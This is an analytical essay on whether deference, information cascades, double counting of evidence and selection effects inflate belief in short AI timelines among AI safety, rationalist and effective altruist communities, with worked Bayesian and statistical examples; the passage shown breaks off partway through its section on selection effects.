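# Do Social Pressures Inflate Belief in Short AI Timelines?

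## What the charge of social bias claims

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People use these forecasts to choose careers, decide which research to fund, and argue for or against laws. In the AI safety, rationalist and effective altruist communities, many people expect AI that matches or exceeds human ability within a few years. Critics, many of them members of these communities, suspect that this expectation is partly social. People may pick it up from colleagues they admire, gain standing by voicing it, or hold it out of fear, excitement or loyalty. Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay is mostly about money and standing, while the rationalist writer Valentine has written more about fear. The suspicion is plausible enough to deserve a proper test, but people usually state it as one claim when it is several, and evidence for one gives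 little support to the others.

### A date, a probability and a definition

Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, though people often give only its median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 gives some level of AI a 25% chance of arriving within three years, 50% within six and 80% within twenty. The median is the end of 2032. The probability of arrival averages about eight percentage points a year for the first six years and about two a year for the next fourteen. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2046 and the possibility that it never happens. Anyone who puts substantial probability on arrival within about ten years holds short timelines. This forecaster therefore holds short timelines while also putting the odds at three to one against arrival by the end of 2029.

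The phrase "AGI by 2030" reduces a forecast to one date, so a listener cannot tell whether the speaker means a 10% chance or a 90% chance, or what would count as AGI. Artificial general intelligence is broadly AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, but working definitions vary. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and "most" is a much lower bar than "nearly all". Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that the evidence already clearly shows that it does. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Benaich grades the report's old predictions every year, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that one.

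The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example of a usable question. The institute asked a panel about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median year for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, is 2047. It is easy to leave out the condition when repeating these dates. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though these figures are rough because they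 combine medians of separate answers.

Forecasts can vary widely with how a question is asked, even when it is worded carefully. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. A separate question asked the same about every *occupation*, which is nearly the same event, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. On the question about tasks, researchers who named a year for each given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each given year put it 34 years away.

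Forecasters also predict different stages of the same process. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. AI researchers tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

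### Who the movement is

"The movement" here means three communities, and many people belong to all three. AI safety researchers work on preventing advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a website about how to reason well, and many took up AI risk early. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and a large part of that community now works on AI.

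Some of them work or have worked at the companies building the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Paul Christiano ran a safety team at OpenAI before founding an independent research organisation. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of effective altruist work on AI, and later joined Anthropic. But most employees of AI companies have no tie to the movement, and many of its members would like those companies to stop.

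Members also disagree on dates, so critics who say what "the movement" believes are describing a tendency with some exceptions. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi debates the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, who puts about 50% on rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. In an older post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi put 3–10% on AGI within the next ten to fifteen years and gave a median of around 2075.

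### Three ways to be overconfident

Critics who call the movement's confidence inflated may mean any of three things. One is that a forecaster's median is too early, for example 2029 when the evidence supports 2036.

The spread can also be too narrow. Someone who gives 25% within five years, 50% within six and 80% within eight has the same median as the forecaster in the worked example, but has nearly ruled out the 2040s. This person is making a much stronger claim about how well anyone understands AI progress, and you can't see that by comparing medians. Kokotajlo, the best-known forecaster with short timelines, has not made this mistake, at least in his stated forecast. In the first half of 2026, his distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

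The remaining fault is in what a group talks about. Its members can hold sensible distributions and still spend most of their time discussing the early end, until newcomers and journalists mistake it for the forecast. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the obvious example. On publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and that of a co-author, Eli Lifland, was 2031. The choice of 2027 was defensible because these distributions have long right tails, which put the single most likely year before the median. But even the most likely year can be improbable, and many readers took the scenario as a prediction.

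Each fault produces different evidence. If the median is too early, predicted dates will eventually pass, one after another, without the predicted events. If the spread is too narrow, events will too often come earlier or later than the forecast range allows. Detecting lopsided talk requires comparing what people publish with the numbers they give when asked.

### Believing early dates and planning for them

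Preparing for early arrival is different from any of these faults. Suppose a researcher gives advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and thinks an hour of safety work does five times as much good in that case, because fewer people will have had time to help. Work aimed at early arrival then has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work aimed at later arrival. The researcher should lean toward work aimed at early arrival, even while believing there is an 80% chance that advanced AI won't arrive within three years.

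Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, reasons in roughly this way in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027, and he worries that some people are overreacting. He still rejects any plan that assumes such AI will arrive later, and any plan that fails if it doesn't arrive in 2027. This reasoning is not unique to the movement. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for plausible, consequential contingencies without waiting for agreement on how probable they are.

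So an outsider who infers members' beliefs from grants, job adverts and conference talks will tend to think they expect AGI sooner than they do. Members can make the same mistake. Tsvi worries in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that people fail to separate "AGI comes soon" from a shared resolve to work against the danger. If doubting the date seems like abandoning that effort, people will scrutinize the date less than they should.

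Planning weight is not a complete defence, though, because the factor of five above is itself a judgement, and social pressure could inflate it as easily as a probability. Tsvi also points out that a correct shared belief can produce bad collective choices. If each funder separately backs whatever ranks first on the shared list, projects that take thirty years to produce results get no money, even if everyone agrees that a thirty-year timeline is quite possible.

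### Four claims

Taken apart, the charge of social bias consists of four claims:

1. Members of the movement hold shorter timelines than comparable outsiders.
2. Part of that gap has social causes.
3. Those causes push, on balance, toward early dates.
4. The push is large enough to change decisions.

A critic needs all of them, and each can be true while the next is false.

The gap itself looks real. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a 20% chance that a somewhat less capable system would arrive by 2039. Definitions therefore do not obviously explain the difference, although the institute also required commercial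 availability and a cost ceiling. Timing explains some of it, because the experts answered in April and May, before the evidence that moved Lifland and colleagues most. Grace and colleagues shifted a median by 69 years with a change of wording, so two surveys with different questions cannot show exactly how many years wide the gap is. But the gap does not disappear altogether, because Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

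A real gap may have no social cause. Members spend more time reading about AI than most people do, and they may have noticed something sooner. Tsvi heard such a wide variety of reasons for expecting AGI soon that several explanations seemed possible. The conclusion might be overdetermined, or all the reasons might rest on a single unstated assumption. The other two explanations are social: the people Tsvi talked to might be a heavily selected group, or they might believe the conclusion for some other reason and rationalise afterwards.

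Social causes need not push forecasts toward early dates. Demski says in the Tsvi debate that talking with Tsvi or Sam Eisenstat has moved Demski's median to decades away, and that talking with Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau has moved it to single-digit years. This is a clear admission of social influence in both directions. Academics and officials may also shade their forecasts late to avoid sounding foolish. If so, part of the gap between their forecasts and the movement's is social, but the distortion is in their forecasts rather than the movement's.

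Finally, social pressure can bias people toward early dates without mattering much. If it raises their probability of short timelines from 25% to 40%, a funder who would pay for urgent projects at any probability above 15% funds them either way, but a student who would give up a five-year doctorate only above 35% changes their decision. Whether the bias matters depends on where people's thresholds lie, which critics rarely ask about.

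### Putting a size on it

By late 2026, the claim that short timelines rest only on mood is no longer tenable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own models had put the chance of that happening by then below 4%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters, Todd included, had predicted slower progress over the previous eighteen months than occurred, though there is more to the record of forecasts than this. The remaining dispute is over how far social pressure moves people beyond what such evidence supports.

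METR's estimate is *direct evidence*, meaning a fact or argument about AI itself, such as a measured capability or a known bottleneck. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, and the fact that they expect this is *testimonial evidence*, meaning evidence that somebody holds or states a belief. The distinction is less clear in practice, because hardly any reader could repeat METR's work and nearly everyone takes it on trust.

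Either kind of evidence should move a belief by an amount that depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule, known as Bayesian updating, is simplest in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives expert-beating AI before 2028 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. They read METR's estimate and judge it three times as probable if such AI will arrive by then as if it won't. Their odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. Now suppose a month among excited colleagues, who offer no new information, doubles the odds again to 6 to 4, or 60%. That doubling is the social distortion, and the critic can fairly object to the 17 percentage points it added. The same doubling would lift someone at 2% only to about 4%, so the harm from a given amount of pressure depends on the probability the person had already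 reached from the evidence.

An observer sees the 60% but not the factors behind it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly on METR's report, because the report is evidence about automating AI research and not about whether an automated researcher would go on to beat experts in every other field. Someone who doubts that further step could reasonably use a likelihood ratio much closer to one and stay near 20%, while Lifland and colleagues moved a long way. Two people can therefore end up 20 or 30 points apart with no social pressure on either, so a critic who wants to measure the pressure first has to work out how far the evidence alone should have moved them.

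## Deference and counting the same evidence twice

Other people's forecasts are evidence, so someone who moves toward them isn't necessarily giving way to pressure. *Deference* means moving a belief toward another person's because that person holds it, and most people do it on most subjects. A forecaster's *independent impression* is what they would believe from direct evidence alone, while their *all-things-considered view* also takes other people's opinions into account. When asked for a timeline, people often give their all-things-considered view, and listeners may mistake it for an independent impression.

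Suppose a well-known forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, while ten colleagues would each say 20% on their own. The average of these eleven independent estimates is about 23%. Out of respect, each colleague then moves halfway toward the well-known forecaster and says 35%. A newcomer who averages all eleven answers now gets about 36%. The well-known forecaster's estimate had one eleventh of the weight in the first average and has six elevenths in the second. Each colleague behaved reasonably, but the newcomer can't tell from the answers alone that the colleagues deferred.

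### How a cascade forms

In an information cascade, people's own evidence stops reaching the group. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something. At the outset, adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person gets one private clue, which points the right way with probability *p*, and sees what everyone before them chose, but not their clues. Each person then picks the option that seems more likely to be right, and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

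Suppose Ann and Bob each have a clue about whether AGI is near, and each clue is right 70% of the time. Ann answers first and follows her clue, since she has no other evidence. Bob can work out Ann's clue from her answer. If his own clue agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol answers third. If Ann and Bob gave different answers, their clues cancel and she is in the position Ann was in. If both said yes, the odds are about 3 to 1, or 75%, because Ann's clue was certainly a yes and Bob's probably was. If Carol's own clue is a no, the odds drop only to 1.3 to 1, or 57%, so she still says yes. Because she would have said yes whatever her clue was, the fourth person learns nothing from her answer, faces the same 3 to 1 odds and says yes too, as does everyone after that.

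After two people, the chance that a cascade has started on the right answer is 0.7 × 1.7 / 2 = 59.5%, and the chance that one has started on the wrong answer is 0.3 × 1.3 / 2 = 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases, the process starts again with the next pair, so about 25% of cascades end up wrong (19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5)). The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about 1 in 2,400.

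One person guessing alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so the line of ten thousand people is only five percentage points more accurate than a single guess. If nine people wrote down their clues before talking and then took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 10% of the time. Three people voting this way would be wrong 22% of the time, which is still better than the line of ten thousand.

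Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested this with real people. One of two urns was chosen, and participants took turns to draw a ball from it privately and announce which urn they thought it was. They earned money for guessing right, and a single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. The early draws made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them (73%). Some cascades were wrong because the first draws happened to be unrepresentative and later participants followed the announcements against their own draws. Each round had only six guessers, so the experiment is a poor guide to how long a wrong cascade would last.

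Critics of the movement sometimes use "cascade" to mean any overconfident consensus, but the model doesn't predict overconfidence. Carol knows how little evidence her answer rests on. Like her, everyone who follows should be about 75% confident before looking at their own clue, and 57% or 88% confident afterward. A cascade can therefore explain why a whole group gives the same wrong answer, but if its hundredth member is 99% sure, that person has made a further mistake. Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes one contrary clue, no better than the clue each person already has, the next person whose own clue is also contrary will disagree with the group.

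The model fits some of the movement's behaviour better than the rest. It assumes that people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them, whereas members of the movement publish their arguments at length. They also tend to give probabilities, which reveal more than a yes or a no. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calculates the effect of letting people choose from more answers on a scale between 0 and 1. If their clues are right 70% of the time, going from three possible answers to five cuts the typical error of the final consensus from 0.5 to below 0.2. But if the clues are right only 51% of the time, even 49 possible answers are no better than three. Evidence about when AGI will arrive may well have been closer to this weaker kind for much of the time people were forming these views.

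Career decisions fit the model more closely. When four of a student's friends abandon doctorates to work on AI safety, the student may see their choices but none of their reasoning. The student may also misread those choices. In the model, a yes means that someone thinks yes is the likelier answer, but a friend can sensibly leave for a 20% chance of early AGI if the work would matter enough in that case.

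The movement also has members whose opinions count for more. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such people fashion leaders. If Ann's clue is known to be even slightly better than everyone else's, Bob copies her when their clues conflict instead of tossing a coin. Everyone after him copies her too, and they are then right about 70% of the time instead of 75%. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which keeps junior judges from copying senior ones.

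### Ten voices, one source

Double counting is a different mistake, and it does produce overconfidence. Someone who starts at even odds on a claim and hears an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. If they then hear the same argument from nine more people and treat all ten as independent, they multiply by 3 ten times and reach odds of 59,049 to 1, or over 99.99%. Few people would go that far, but counting the argument just twice raises the 75% to 90%, and counting it three times raises it to 96%.

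If each of the nine who repeated the argument checked it and would have reported any flaw they found, their agreement is still evidence that it has no obvious flaws. But it doesn't add nine more reasons to believe the conclusion.

People count the same evidence twice even when they know exactly where their information came from. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants used four equally reliable computer signals to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. One group saw the signals directly. The other saw the first signal and then its average with each of the other three. In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw these as 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. They could recover the original signals with easy arithmetic, and participants had to pass a quiz on how the averages worked before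 starting. The median estimate was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for someone who fully corrected for the repeated signal, to 1, for someone who ignored the repetition. In their main experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.05 among those who saw separate signals and 0.68 among those who saw the averages. Most people in the second group either corrected for the repetition almost fully or hardly corrected for it at all. Tripling the payments made people work longer but didn't make them more accurate. Showing the same people both versions of the task did help, because it drew their attention to the repetition. The mistake also nearly disappeared when there were only two signals. A member of the movement who hears about timelines from forty people, with no diagram of who talked to whom, has a much harder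 task than anyone in the laboratory did.

Neither mistake favours early dates. In the experiment, double counting exaggerated whatever the first computer reported, high or low, and a cascade can settle on "not soon" as easily as on "soon". Daniel Kokotajlo has even argued that cascades make timelines longer. A critic who blames deference for *short* timelines also has to show that the people others deferred to gave early dates.

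### How many opinions a crowd contains

Real opinions usually overlap without being copies. Suppose *n* people make equally accurate estimates, and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each estimate has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has variance *v/n*. A correlation of *r* between the estimates raises that to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel. Dividing *v* by this variance gives the effective number of independent estimates.

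For fifty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 50 / 25.5, or about two. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. Five thousand such people would still amount to about two. At a correlation of 0.1, fifty people would amount to more than eight.

This matters most for the width of a forecast. Suppose each of the fifty has a typical error of ten years. If their errors were independent, their average would have a typical error of about 1.4 years, and someone who trusted it could nearly rule out any date far from the group's median. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of about seven years. Deferring to such a group should pull a person's median toward the group's and narrow their range a little, but anyone who ends up with a range of three or four years has counted the same few opinions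 many times.

Nobody knows the right *r* for AI timelines. It measures shared *errors*, so agreement alone doesn't establish it, and AGI's arrival is a one-off event with no past errors to measure. The next best option is to ask people where their opinions came from.

### The same ten people

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people quoting timelines had worked out their own. If so, people in the community were treating one another's views as independent when everything they knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke expected this to make timelines too resistant to change, since people would think they had more evidence than they did. People might also come to believe that the community had largely settled the question because they kept hearing the same answers, and groups of friends might converge for no good reason.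 Clarke proposed that people name whoever they were deferring to.

Evan Gaensbauer replied with an example from 2018. More than a dozen people had told Gaensbauer that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. Gaensbauer talked to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. So the dozen were largely repeating one person's view. The prediction came true about a year later, though by 2022 Gaensbauer could no longer remember what it was. Anyone who deferred to the dozen would have reached the right conclusion while overestimating how many people had looked into it.

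Clarke ran a survey in October 2022 to find out who the ten people were. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report forecasting AI from the computing power that brains and evolution seem to have needed. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Next came Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is probably the best-known advocate of the view that AI will cause catastrophe. Each of these four came up roughly twice as often as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a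 third changed the order slightly but left the general picture almost the same.

Clarke also grouped these people, because some of them reason from similar assumptions. The first group was Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report, the second was Yudkowsky and MIRI, and the third was Kokotajlo alone. Grouped this way, the five people named most often count as three sources.

Clarke was nevertheless surprised by how varied the answers were and by how many people said they relied on themselves. That number may be inflated. Clarke suggested that people with their own views had more reason to respond, because having one is "cool", and a reader proposed describing the results as whom people *claim* to defer to. There was also no clear line between deferring to an argument and having examined it. Some respondents named less famous people, who may themselves have deferred to Cotra or Yudkowsky.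 If so, deference was more concentrated than the survey shows. The figures are also four years old, and they can't be generalized to the whole movement because the 91 respondents were volunteers.

The survey recorded whom respondents deferred to but not the dates, so it can't show whether deference made timelines shorter or longer. But Cotra's median at the time was about 2040, down from around 2050 in her report two years earlier, while Kokotajlo was talking about five to seven years. A respondent whose independent impression was 2030 would have moved later by deferring to Cotra, the most popular authority on the list.

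### Borrowed reasons

Being careful about testimony is hard because much of it looks like direct evidence. In a comment on Clarke's post, Emrik described a listener who is told that AI is some number of years away for certain technical reasons. The listener thinks he believes the claim because of those reasons, when he really believes it because of the speaker's reputation and the reasons are an excuse. Clarke admitted to having done this "loads". Emrik added that an argument has usually passed through several filters before anyone hears it. A person who seeks out believers in short timelines will hear good arguments for short timelines whether or not timelines are short, so hearing one more is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio fairly close to one.

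A person can also double count evidence on their own. Suppose someone moves from even odds to 3 to 1 because they trust an expert's opinion. A month later they read the expert's main argument, find it convincing, and move to 9 to 1. But the expert held the opinion because of that argument, so the reader has counted it once as testimony and once as direct evidence.

Abram Demski candidly describes moving between timelines of decades and single-digit years, depending on the company. Under Bayesian updating, the order of the evidence doesn't matter. Doubling the odds and then halving them gives the same result as halving and then doubling. If the last conversation determines the estimate, something besides evidence is affecting it. It might be deference. It might also be memory, a milder fault, if each conversation revives considerations that Demski had stopped keeping in mind.

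In the 2025 debate with Tsvi, Demski said the swings had come on top of a general drift toward shorter timelines, and gave two reasons for now leaning to the short end. One was o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, which suggested that companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped yielding progress. The other was an argument in *AI 2027* that language models needn't improve evenly, because progress in the abilities that speed up AI research would later lead to progress in the others. The first reason is direct evidence, and anyone can check the argument behind the second. But that argument came from Kokotajlo and colleagues, and Kokotajlo was already one of the two people who moved Demski toward early dates when Demski spent time with them.

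Demski also argued during the debate that it would be an odd coincidence if AI progress stopped right around the human level. Tsvi answered that models learn mostly from text written by humans, so one might expect them to stop there. Demski agreed that this invalidated the argument as stated, but still expected rapid progress. This was not necessarily rationalisation, because Demski had given the reason about o1 before the exchange began. Losing one of several arguments should make a person slightly less confident, but readers of a debate can't see how much it did.

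Tsvi Benson-Tilsen made a much broader accusation in a LessWrong thread about *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), a *Palladium* essay which claims that there is no good argument for when AGI might arrive. One commenter agreed that the case for short timelines was essentially "vibes-based". Another thought it weaker than its supporters assume, but not as weak as that. Benson-Tilsen replied that people with short timelines can repeat sentences that somebody once produced for a legitimate reason, but that many of them produced none of those sentences while trying to work out when AGI would come. He said that these people had the timeline first and picked up the sentences afterwards, so their belief really is all vibes.

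One respondent objected that being persuaded by other people's arguments is fine, and that most people do check them. This respondent hadn't come up with the reasons for short timelines but had thought about them, and considered o1 and its successor o3 blatant evidence. Benson-Tilsen doubted that many people check in a way that protects them, because most can't hold an interesting conversation on the subject. In Benson-Tilsen's view, they lack what people learn by working through a question, such as examples that survive cross-examination or a list of remaining uncertainties. The respondent offered a bet on the next five years and asked what method would be better. Benson-Tilsen wasn't keen on formal betting and advised actually doubting the claim, then thinking it through.

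Someone else pointed out that people hold nearly all beliefs this way unless they are trivial to check, and that it often works. Benson-Tilsen conceded most of this but thought timelines were a bad subject for it, because the field is unusually uncertain, deference and hype are strong in it, and the answer affects where a lot of money goes. Benson-Tilsen had raised human intelligence enhancement with more than five funders in or near the movement, and every one had said that it didn't matter because timelines were short.

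The objectors are right that who invented a reason is irrelevant. Hardly anyone who believes in evolution discovered the fossil evidence. But it does matter whether the belief would change if the reason failed, and Benson-Tilsen's complaint is strongest on that point. Its only evidence about the movement, though, is one person's impressions of an unknown number of conversations. Lively conversation is also a doubtful test, because it favours people who enjoy arguing and fails those who have sensibly deferred to a good source and know it. Nobody in the thread tried the test on people with long timelines, many of whom presumably got their arguments from other people too.

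### Why deferring is still sensible

Very few people could produce a useful timeline on their own. They would need to understand how AI systems improve with computing power, how much of AI research AI can already do, and what might slow progress, then turn all of that into dates. Someone who refuses on principle to defer to others will usually end up with a worse forecast, and may still be just as influenced by friends.

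Carol was right to ignore her clue, and the arithmetic of overlapping opinions also supports deference, though people usually cite it as a warning. Fifty opinions that carry only as much information as two independent ones are still a better guide than one. In the earlier example, a person with a typical error of ten years could cut it to seven by adopting the group's average. This assumes the person is no better informed than the others, but most people should assume that about themselves.

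Carol improves her own answer by copying, but everyone after her loses the benefit of her clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe how a group can benefit from members who overrate their own judgement. If Bob wrongly thinks his clue is better than Ann's, he follows it when he would otherwise have tossed a coin, and Carol learns what it was. A stubborn forecaster with odd views may therefore help the movement, even when wrong. A less stubborn person can do the same by reporting an independent impression while acting on an all-things-considered view.

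How much to update on other people's opinions depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Aaron Mai, commenting on Clarke's post, cited a rule that someone with no evidence of their own should multiply their odds by the other person's. Under that rule, a person at even odds who hears 75% from two colleagues goes to 9 to 1, or 90%. That is right if the colleagues have separate evidence, but if both got their 75% from the same report, the answer is still 75%. In most real cases it is somewhere in between.

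### Asking several chatbots

People can now also defer to AI models, and someone who asks three companies' models the same question may feel they have had three opinions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are well behind the current models, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known answers. A model's error on each question was its probability minus 1 if the event happened, or just its probability if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. By the formula above, three such models amount to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro puts it at 1.3).

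Some of the models may have seen the answers in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make a crowd of fifty about as informative as three to eight independent forecasters.

That comparison probably overstates the difference. If the questions were about fair coin tosses, two perfect forecasters would both say 50% every time, and their errors would match exactly even though neither had copied the other. Some of the 0.77 must come from such shared bad luck. The human range also comes from other research on other tasks. Separating shared luck from shared mistakes would require the errors of individual people on the same 568 questions. Still, all three models overestimated how often the answer would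 be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which luck is unlikely to explain.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models had influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd moved toward the forecasts the models later gave. But the crowd was also moving toward the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement toward the models' forecasts was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence.

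The influence may instead have run from people to models. Across five subject areas, the crowd's average errors before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors, which suggests that the models had picked up human biases from human writing. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with five subjects and only 60 later questions, that drop could easily be chance. In technology, the crowd before ChatGPT overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the models did, though this comes from just 16 questions.

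The Metaculus crowd was still much more accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three models. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Newer models may have closed that gap, but better accuracy wouldn't make them independent. None of Spiro's results concern AGI dates. The overlap could be worse there, since members of the movement presumably wrote much of the models' training text about AI timelines. A member who asks a model for a second opinion may partly get the movement's own views back.

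## Group membership and identity: who joins, who leaves and who is heard

A group can hold unusual views about AGI even if none of its members defer to anyone, because people with those views may be more likely to join, less likely to leave, or better at getting attention. These *selection effects* can produce an extreme group whose members all reason well.

### Who joins

Suppose 1,000 people each look into AI carefully and alone. The evidence supports a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, and their estimates scatter around that figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Anyone more than one standard deviation above the average, which means above 28%, finds the matter urgent enough to join a group that works on it. About 159 people do. If the cutoff is *c* standard deviations above the average, the typical member is this many standard deviations above it:

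average of those who join = φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff, and Φ(c) is the share of people below the cutoff. For a cutoff of 1, this gives 0.242 / 0.159, or about 1.5. The average member therefore puts the chance at about 32%. The members reasoned as well as the 841 people who stayed away, but their errors were mostly in the same direction.

The more people have to give up to join, the more convinced they have to be. If the cutoff is the average, half of the 1,000 people join, and their average estimate is 26%. If the cutoff is two standard deviations above the average, only about 23 join, and their average estimate is 39%.

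People now risk much less by joining the movement. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes a computer science professor who avoided AI safety because it was a "fringe" topic that would have ended the professor's funding. The subject is now fashionable. Applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Recent recruits should therefore be less unusual than the people who joined when it was riskier. But the early joiners include Yudkowsky, Christiano and Karnofsky, who were among the people Clarke's respondents most often deferred to.

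Surveys that ask specialists whether their subject matters face the same problem. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, about 15% accepted or leaned toward theism, compared with about 72% of those who specialised in the philosophy of religion. Studying the arguments for God may tend to convince people, or believers may be more likely to study them.

In 2011, Taillandier and colleagues recount, Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, partly because few people who were well placed to judge its mission endorsed it. A few years later, Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks of advanced AI than the philosopher Nick Bostrom or MIRI's staff. That may well have been true, but people rarely spend a decade on a danger they consider remote, so those who have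 thought about it longest will usually be people who were worried early on.

The movement's members may instead differ from other people because of what they know. Suppose the 159 had studied trends in computing power that the others had never seen, and anyone who studied those trends would arrive at 32%. This group would look just like the first one from outside, but you could tell them apart by paying people to study the subject, regardless of their prior views. The paid group should end up near 20% if members differ only in their errors, and near 32% if they differ in their knowledge.

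AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, which somewhat favours the second explanation. But a group selected for high estimates will look wise whenever the truth is higher than most people thought, even if its members had no special knowledge. An outsider who can't tell which explanation is right should move part of the way toward the group's view.

### Who stops reading

Readers also select themselves while following an argument. The case for early AGI has several steps, for example:

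1. Computing power will keep growing.
2. More of it will keep producing better models.
3. Those models will take over AI research.
4. Automated research will supply whatever is still missing.

Suppose each reader has a 70% chance of accepting each step and stops at the first one that seems wrong. Out of 1,000 readers, 300 stop at the first step, 210 at the second, 147 at the third and 103 at the fourth. The other 240 accept the conclusion.

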